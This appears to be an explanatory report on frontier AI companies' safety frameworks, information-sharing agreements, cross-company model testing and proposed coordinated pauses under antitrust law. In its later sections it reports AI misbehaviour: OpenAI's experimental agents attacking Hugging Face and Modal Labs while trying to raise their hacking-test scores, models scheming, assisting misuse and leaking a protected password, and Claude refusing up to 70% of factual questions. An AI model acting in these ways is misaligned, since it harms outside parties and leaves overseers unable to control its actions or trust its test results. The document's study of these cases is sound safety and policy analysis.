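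| Safeguard | Protections against misuse and theft | Formerly a fixed set of protections called ASL-3; now more flexible responses | A mitigation plan, or no deployment until the company has dealt with the risk |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, who can override an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company, with a Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviews of Risk Reports | An "appropriate governance function" |

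OpenAI's threshold is the most detailed of the three. A model meets it by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, measured against what that person could have done with 2021 tools, according to the text quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This gives testers a baseline and a type of user, but no success rate. AI Lab Watch objected that it was unclear whether the model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, which is the same point Companies A and B disagreed about in the invented example.

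Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse describe in words how a model could help an attacker. The company identifies these thresholds through "ongoing analysis", which the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted the framework did not detail. The 2026 panel praised DeepMind for tying its security measures to an established scale from the research organisation RAND, but criticised it for leaving unclear who has the authority to decide.

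Anthropic's old policy came closest to an exact promise that the listed protections would be in place if a model reached a given capability level. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund described it as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and has outsiders review them. Readers can see more of the company's reasoning, but it is harder for them to tell whether the company has broken a commitment.

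All three companies also have trouble measuring how much a model helps a novice. The most direct method is to give some novices the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare the results. The 2026 panel found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model the panel assessed. Companies rely on indirect tests instead, and each decides for itself what the results mean.

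Thresholds have still affected what companies do. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. In 2026 it disclosed that, for cyberattacks, it had placed its earlier models at "High" but could no longer rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the next level up. Without a framework, OpenAI would have had no thresholds to compare its test results with and less reason to announce the results.

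### Competitor clauses

The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Several signatories have since written one into their own frameworks.

In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable ones. Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Later that year, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a provision that the company could consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors had already released.

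Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its earlier promise had been the strongest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally and added the appendix on competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute's panel, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what rivals do. The panel found that Meta had also weakened its pause commitment.

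Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that stopping alone would achieve little. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had learned of the policy's shortcomings over more than two years, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent. The company has since offered to pause if its rivals do too.

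Critics replied that Anthropic had known about competition when it made the promise. In the forum debate on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one argued that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly. This criticism is mostly fair. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but that passage was easy to miss, and many readers took the promise as unconditional. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that Anthropic consulted no affected parties, outside safety researchers or governments before making the change.

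Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but gave it credit for admitting this openly. He thought it better to withdraw a promise in public than to break it quietly later. But one member of the Future of Life Institute's panel judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel worried more broadly that if every company may loosen its commitments when others do, they could all end up doing so.

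A competitor clause could also have the opposite effect. In the earlier game between two companies, suppose A will take precautions only if B does, and B knows this. B then gets 3 for taking precautions and 1 for skipping them, so it takes them. If A instead promised to take precautions whatever B did, B could still get 4 by skipping them.

Mutual restraint works only if each company believes the others will be careful in return. A company that sets its own thresholds, judges its own tests and can rewrite both gives a rival little to rely on. Having more companies makes this trust harder still. OpenAI's clause allowing it to lower its standards applies when "another developer" is careless, which could include DeepSeek, a company that never signed at Seoul and has no framework. One reckless company could then give all the others an excuse. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival,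 which limits how far its standards could fall, though by an unspecified amount.

### What changed between versions

Zhu studied how the frameworks changed across twelve revisions by seven companies. The study compared 710 individual commitments before and after revision and gave each a label such as kept, strengthened, weakened or removed. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

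Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, those 230 make up just under half of the total, so the frameworks have grown even as many older commitments have been weakened. An AI model did the first round of labelling, and only Zhu checked the labels by hand. Repeat runs with other models changed the percentages by a few points but did not reverse the main findings.

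Some of the changes are small edits that remove what an outsider could measure. One of DeepMind's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. DeepMind also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" for making decisions. OpenAI's first framework committed the company to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. The 2025 version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, but this change was not among the twelve items in its list of changes.

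When companies published an account of a revision, they failed to make clear 64% of the significant changes and gave no hint of 30%. They failed to make clear 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This difference could be unintentional, since staff who are proud of a new measure will naturally write about it. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. It explained at length why it had dropped the promise to pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

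The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes, "including their reasons". Anthropic and OpenAI partly kept that promise. xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, once weakening a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. According to Zhu, it published no account of any of the revisions. Posting a new version without comment might count as a public update, but it gives no reasons, so xAI appears to have broken one of the few Seoul promises that an outsider can check.

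## Sharing threat information and testing each other's models

In 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all of them signatories to the Seoul commitments, signed an agreement on sharing information about threats to their models. That year OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Both arrangements were narrower than the Seoul commitments, and neither could delay or block a release, but they were more specific about what the companies would do.

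### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

At the White House in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to "establish or join" a forum for safety standards. They launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, according to the dates on its *Publications* page, so they were probably already planning it when they made the promise. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Membership* page, a company must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years and show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

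The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A model launched in December 2026 would have to beat those already in wide use by December 2025. Unlike the White House text, this definition gives a cutoff date and refers to benchmarks, although it doesn't specify which ones.

Membership is still small. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that no start-ups belong and that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member. Mistral and the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments are not members either.

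The Forum's members fund and oversee it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of six people, one from each company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs. At its launch, the Forum planned to set up within months an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*). The Forum's current description of its governance lists only the director and the members' board.

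The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for companies the size of its members. The founding members and several philanthropists separately put together a $12 million AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. One grant helped pay for a 322-question test of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses.

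The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and doesn't lobby. Three of its founders are now planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What the companies agreed to share

The Forum announced the sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work with its members' experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts sharing to member companies and to three kinds of information:

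- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A company might share who seems to be behind an attack, how they got in and what traces they left.
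- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what a company may do with information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests, detecting misuse and preparing for incidents. A company that learns how someone broke a rival's model can test its own model with the same attack and train it to resist, but by implication it can't use the rival's weakness in a sales presentation.

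The Forum lists three publications about the agreement, but none includes the agreement's text or explains how information gets from one company to the others. The Forum has said that before the agreement, it helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. It has since set up sharing protocols and technical infrastructure for confidential exchanges.

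Suppose a researcher at company A finds a passage of text that makes most chatbots explain how to grow a dangerous virus. This is a vulnerability, so A can share it. The passage presumably goes through the Forum's secure channel to safety researchers at the other five companies, who try it on their own models and build defences. The public is not told, and the Forum has not explained whether A can fix its own model before sharing the passage, or whether all five companies get every item.

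A may not have to share the passage at all. Meserole (2026) called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in written testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*. "Voluntary" could mean that companies were free to sign, or that each company still chooses what to share after signing. The March 2025 announcement describes the sharing itself as voluntary, which makes the second reading more likely. If so, the firm obligations probably fall on the companies that receive information.

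The answers to the six questions, based on the Forum's public descriptions, are much fuller for using information than for sharing it.

| Question | Sharing information | Using what a rival shares |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Probably nobody; each member chooses | The company that receives it |
| What must they do? | Keep to the three categories if they share | Use it only for the nine permitted purposes |
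| What triggers it? | Not stated | Receiving the information |
| By when? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who checks? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows a breach? | Not stated | Not stated |

### What the companies have shared so far

The Forum first reported results in February 2026. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

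Neither account describes any of those improvements or gives the number of items shared. The claims are plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others and each company gains from an early warning. But they come from an organisation that its members fund and oversee, and they give little indication of how much the companies exchanged.

The best-documented use concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. It is called "adversarial" when a competitor secretly collects huge numbers of a model's answers in breach of its developer's terms. The competitor's model can gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

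In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. But two months later, Meserole told Congress that antitrust law had forced the members to take "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

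Both accounts could be true if the companies share some signs of copying but don't agree on a response. An article in Just Security goes further and says that American companies are not working together to stop the copying. The people who wrote it helped develop a legislative proposal to protect such cooperation, so they have a reason to emphasise how much of it current law prevents.

Distillation also differs from most of what the agreement covers because stopping it protects the companies' revenue as well as the public. One proposal is for companies to share details of suspicious accounts, the sources of their traffic, and scrambled copies of their prompts. If six competitors shared a list of suspicious accounts, they might all turn away the same customers, so their lawyers have reason to hesitate.

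### Whether the secrecy is worth it

Companies have good reasons to keep most of this information confidential. A published jailbreak helps attackers until every company has fixed the weakness, and a detailed report on what a model knows about viruses could itself be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. It therefore recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme not create a legal duty to report to the government.

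That would probably make the exchanges more candid. It could also mean that six companies know about a danger while no public authority does. The Forum's answer is separate rules for reporting incidents to governments, with clear definitions of what companies must report. Near misses and early warning signs would mostly stay in the voluntary channel.

A signed agreement may still bind the companies more firmly than the White House or Seoul promises. If it clearly limits how members can use shared information, a court could probably enforce that limit against a member that leaked a rival's vulnerability or used it to win customers, as it would with any confidentiality agreement. But a company that shared nothing for a year might not have broken any of the agreement's terms.

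Wang and colleagues could score companies on the White House promises, despite their loose wording, because the text was public. Nobody outside the Forum could do that here. The Forum could allow some outside checking without revealing anything dangerous, for example by publishing how many items each member shared and how many of those led another member to fix something.

Restricting sharing to members also has drawbacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not a Forum member, so a warning sent only to members would not have reached it. The Forum had announced in February that it would try sharing with non-members, but it planned to start with other frontier developers.

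In the same May paper, the Forum made a good case against vague wording, warning that unclear definitions of an incident would leave companies "to interpret open-ended criteria differently" and make their reports impossible to compare. All six of the Forum's members had signed the Seoul commitments, which are also vaguely worded.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The testing exercise of summer 2025 was much more public. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own internal tests. OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August, and Anthropic published its own at the same time on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

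| | OpenAI tested Anthropic's models | Anthropic tested OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Behaviour tested | Obeying the right instructions when they conflict, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming | Flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, helping with misuse, undermining safety tests and oversight |

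All of these models were already on sale. OpenAI tested Claude through the paid public API, so it had roughly the same access as an ordinary customer. However, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe how the models behaved with weaker safeguards than customers' versions had.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic wanted the exercise to help this kind of testing mature and to "establish production-ready best practices".

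### What the tests found

Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date, but they still help show what a rival's tests can and can't reveal.

In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's private instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models did as well as or slightly better than OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

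In one of the stranger failures, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to extract a password and reasoned that it should return an empty answer, but then printed the password while explaining this reasoning.

In the tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude often avoided false statements by refusing, but found that the refusals made it less useful and that its accuracy was still low when it did answer. The models couldn't look anything up during these tests, which made the tests harder than much ordinary use.

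Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. Part of the difference came from mistakes by the automatic grader. After OpenAI accounted for these, Claude was about level with o3 in one of the scenarios.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, which broadly means deceiving people or covertly pursuing a goal they haven't approved. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall. Opus 4 schemed more when it reasoned before answering.

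Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 behaved best in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The results for o4-mini are the best argument for developers to test each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* grouped it with the models that resisted OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but it was among the weaker models when Anthropic tested whether models would help with misuse. A company that relied only on its own jailbreak tests could have thought the model safer than it was.

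OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its tests. Its staff had written some of the attacks by probing OpenAI's own models for weaknesses, then reused them unchanged on Claude. Claude may have scored well on those attacks partly because nobody had searched for weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI also knew its own models better and had made few changes to its tests for Anthropic's. It warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, and against using behaviour in deliberately difficult tests to estimate how often models misbehave in normal use.

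It is harder to tell how much either company learned about its own models. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's results on o3 resembled its own internal findings, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified mostly matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. A company has an obvious reason to say it already knew about its models' faults. OpenAI did credit Anthropic with testing some situations that OpenAI doesn't usually test, such as whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality.

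### What happened after the exercise

The exercise doesn't seem to have obliged either company to do anything further. In its account of the lessons, OpenAI said it hoped the work would show the value of testing across the industry. It mentioned "future iterations" but gave no date for another round, and it didn't promise to fix any particular fault that Anthropic had found. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on flattery, invented facts and misuse.

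In March 2026, Felstead still cited the 2025 exercise as the example of such cooperation. He suggested that the companies might have kept to released models because they feared that collaborating on unreleased ones would attract antitrust regulators. He treated access to unreleased models as a deeper kind of cooperation that still faced this obstacle. The companies may have run further tests in private, but outsiders learn much less from private tests than they did from the two published reports.

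When developers test each other's released models, the public is already exposed to any faults they find. If a rival finds a dangerous fault before release, the developer can fix it or delay the release. After release, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, but customers may already depend on it and attackers may already have found the fault.

Rivals have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look hard for them. But the two companies were about to publish reports on each other, which may have encouraged both to be polite. Independent evaluators don't have that problem, and OpenAI thought the American and British government institutes could be particularly useful in standardising the tests.

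### Why the narrow arrangements were more exact

The most convincing explanation is that each company needed precise terms to protect itself from the other. Anthropic would be unlikely to relax safeguards for a competitor without knowing which models the competitor would test and roughly how. A company that hands over a working attack on its own model wants firm limits on what the recipient does with it. A public pledge, by contrast, gives rivals very little they could misuse, so exact wording mainly makes it easier to catch the company breaking the pledge.

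The lawyers' incentives also change, so a legal department that asks for vague wording in a pledge could reasonably ask for exact wording in a sharing agreement. General statements are safer when a company is talking to investors, as the *Cigna* case showed. But an open-ended agreement between competitors to exchange information could look like a cover for exchanging prices or product plans. The Forum presents its narrow scope as part of how its members manage risk and comply with antitrust law.

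These arrangements are precise partly because the work requires it. A company can promise "appropriate testing" of its "most advanced models", but nobody can run a test without first choosing a model, a way to access it and a set of questions. Precision is also easier for two companies, or even six, because they have fewer differences to settle than the sixteen that signed at Seoul.

The sharing agreement may be less exact than it looks, though. The Forum describes capabilities of concern as those with "the potential to cause large-scale harm to society", which leaves almost as much to judgement as the "severe risks" in the Seoul text. The full agreement could be more precise, or it could contain exceptions that the Forum hasn't mentioned.

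Both arrangements also required little sacrifice from the companies, since no one has to give up a product launch to share a jailbreak or test a model that is already on sale. A joint response to distillation, by contrast, could affect ordinary business decisions, such as whom the companies served and how widely they released their models. According to Meserole, the members had not even discussed what to do about it.

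## Proposals to slow down together and the limits set by antitrust law

In 2026, frontier developers began to discuss slowing down together, which would cost them much more than sharing jailbreaks or testing models already on sale. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop or slow certain work on agreed conditions. Some developers now prefer the word "pacing", which usually means that companies keep building new models but leave time for safety work to keep up. Either way, they would be holding back products that customers want, and an agreement between competitors to do that is highly suspect under American antitrust law.

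### From an offer to pause to a six-week delay

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), none could be confident that the others would follow.

Anthropic returned to the idea in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, an essay from its in-house research institute. The essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. Favaro and Clark warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. They thought this could increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

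The essay stated that if developers could verify that their rivals had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too. Because "we expect" only predicts Anthropic's own behaviour, and the means of verification did not exist, the offer did not immediately oblige Anthropic to do anything. However, the company also announced research and discussions on how to make a pause possible.

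Favaro and Clark acknowledged that much was missing. Developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly kept training could take the lead.

OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. It wrote in a report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. OpenAI also argued that no single company should decide how fast AI develops, but it did not offer to slow its own work.

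In July, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack. The agents also attacked another company, Modal Labs, and were trying to raise their scores on a test of hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

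Altman then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counted 1,293 signatories two days later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

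The letter asked for the ability to slow down but didn't require its signatories to slow anything. Fortune called its language "careful and slightly vague" and suggested this might reflect the political climate in Washington. The wording also suited a group that disagreed about what to do next, as The Decoder noted. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down", but fewer executives would probably have signed a letter demanding that.

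Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He acknowledged that the July incident had hurt nobody, but feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

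His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination between democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

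Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators. Amodei described parts of the second step as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). As reported, these statements showed that rivals were willing to cooperate but specified no speed limit, starting date or method of checking.

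Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader best. This gives rivals and regulators a reason to want the terms in writing, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own, delaying pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the decision.

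| Question | Anthropic's offer in June | Anthropic's delay in November |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Anthropic, alongside its rivals | Anthropic |
| What must they do? | Slow down or temporarily pause | Hold back pretraining of the next model |
| What triggers it? | Rivals stop, and Anthropic can verify it | The company's own decision |
| By when? | No date | November to January, at least six weeks |
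| Who checks? | A system that nobody has built | Embedded evaluators may be able to |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing |

The delay is much more specific than the offer, partly because Anthropic didn't have to agree the terms with anyone. But Amodei moved away from the June essay's language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

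### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group added in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that its model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

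Both descriptions can be right. A six-week delay to a training run could lose Anthropic much of its lead, but its researchers keep working during the delay and its rivals continue as before.

The forecasters expected a larger effect from a different measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If the company continued this as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It would have a larger effect than the training delay because it recurs with each new model.

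Amodei also proposed that the law require every frontier developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated the effect at about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These medians are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Still, if they are roughly right, a modest rule for the whole industry would gain far more time than one company's six-week delay.

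### How a coordinated pause would work

The most developed plan for a joint pause is older than any of these proposals. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett noted that many people wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but few had worked out what should happen when a test found one. Felstead summarises their scheme in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
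2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A stops work and notifies B and C. B is training a similar model, so it stops too. C is building a system that only generates music, so it carries on. A and B then develop safeguards, test them and resume when their models can no longer give that help.

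The third step is the most delicate because B stops even though its own model hasn't failed any test. Without this step, B could overtake A while A fixed the problem, so A would have a reason to hide the result or avoid looking for it. Even with this step, A would lose time by finding a danger, so the scheme works better when somebody other than A runs the tests. It also needs a definition of "similar", or B will argue that its model is different.

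Alaga and Schuett described several versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a developer stop. The last column gives Felstead's view of the antitrust risk.

| Version | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides to, under public pressure | Little |
| Contractual | It has agreed with its competitors to stop | High |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with an auditor requires it to stop | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
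| Statutory | The law requires it to stop | Almost none |

In the voluntary version, developer B can read about developer A's failed test and keep training. Public pressure might persuade B to stop, but the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had plenty of public pressure behind it and did not bring one about.

A contract between the developers would be firmer, because each would promise the others to stop, and the others could check and penalize it if it didn't. But it is also the arrangement that looks most like a cartel.

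In the shared-auditor version, the developers make no direct promises to each other. Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells them when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend. But if each company signs knowing that its rivals have accepted the same terms, and one company's failure stops another's work, the separate contracts have much the same effect as a single agreement.

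A statute would impose the duty on every developer it covered, including those that would never sign a contract. Amodei has proposed something close to this. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power, and for a government power to block releases that present unacceptable risks. His November proposals would extend that power to training and to models that companies use only internally. But stopping one developer's dangerous model would not automatically require its rivals to stop work on similar ones.

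The AI Futures Project supports giving the government that power but would prefer a different trigger for slowing down. It wants to limit the computing power that developers use for AI research, because judging whether a model is too dangerous depends on an immature science. Computing power is easier to measure, so a limit on it would do better on the six questions. But the limit would restrict harmless research along with dangerous research, which could make it harder for companies to defend as a private agreement.

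### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so Anthropic can legally delay its own training for any length of time, and OpenAI can independently decide to do the same. But if each delays because the other has promised to, they could violate Section 1.

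Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. If two developers jointly designed a test for biological risks, a court would ask how this affected the market and whether customers gained. Courts apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement, condemning them without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, output restrictions, which are agreements to make or release less of a product.

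Felstead takes the rule on output from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited the number of football games that universities could show on television. The court wrote that limits on output are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law" because they are so likely to harm competition. A coordinated pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so on its face it limits output.

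The court judged the NCAA under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, because college teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules. It heard the association's justifications and still ruled against it. Developers could also ask to be judged under the rule of reason, but their position is weaker because a company can build and sell a chatbot without agreeing on anything with its competitors.

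Even if a court heard the developers' reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition in its market was too dangerous.

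Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. The second reason doesn't distinguish AI from engineering very well, because the people who drive over a badly built bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The scale of the possible harm is a better distinction. Another is that a pause triggered by a failed test would last only until the companies fixed the problem, while the engineers' ban was permanent and covered safe projects as well as risky ones.

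### Why a pause that works is easier to prove

Felstead's most important argument is that the terms that would make a pause effective are also the terms that would prove an illegal agreement.

| Term | How it helps a pause to hold | What a plaintiff could use it to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to stop | Each company can rely on the others | The companies agreed to limit output |
| A duty to notify rivals | Everyone knows when to stop | They told each other when to do it |
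| Verification | Nobody can cheat in secret | They monitored each other's compliance |
| A penalty for defecting | Cheating stops being profitable | They enforced the agreement |

Companies that secretly fix prices need the same things. A safety agreement has a different purpose, but courts applying the per se rule don't consider purpose.

Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep promises about slowing down vague. A commitment such as "We will stop training within 48 hours of a notice from any signatory" would be the main evidence in a lawsuit, while "We support pacing the frontier" would give a plaintiff little to use. OpenAI's charter, for example, promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it, but in terms too loose to give much basis for a lawsuit. Felstead points out that assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, so carrying out the promise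 could turn OpenAI's own decision into an agreement to restrict output.

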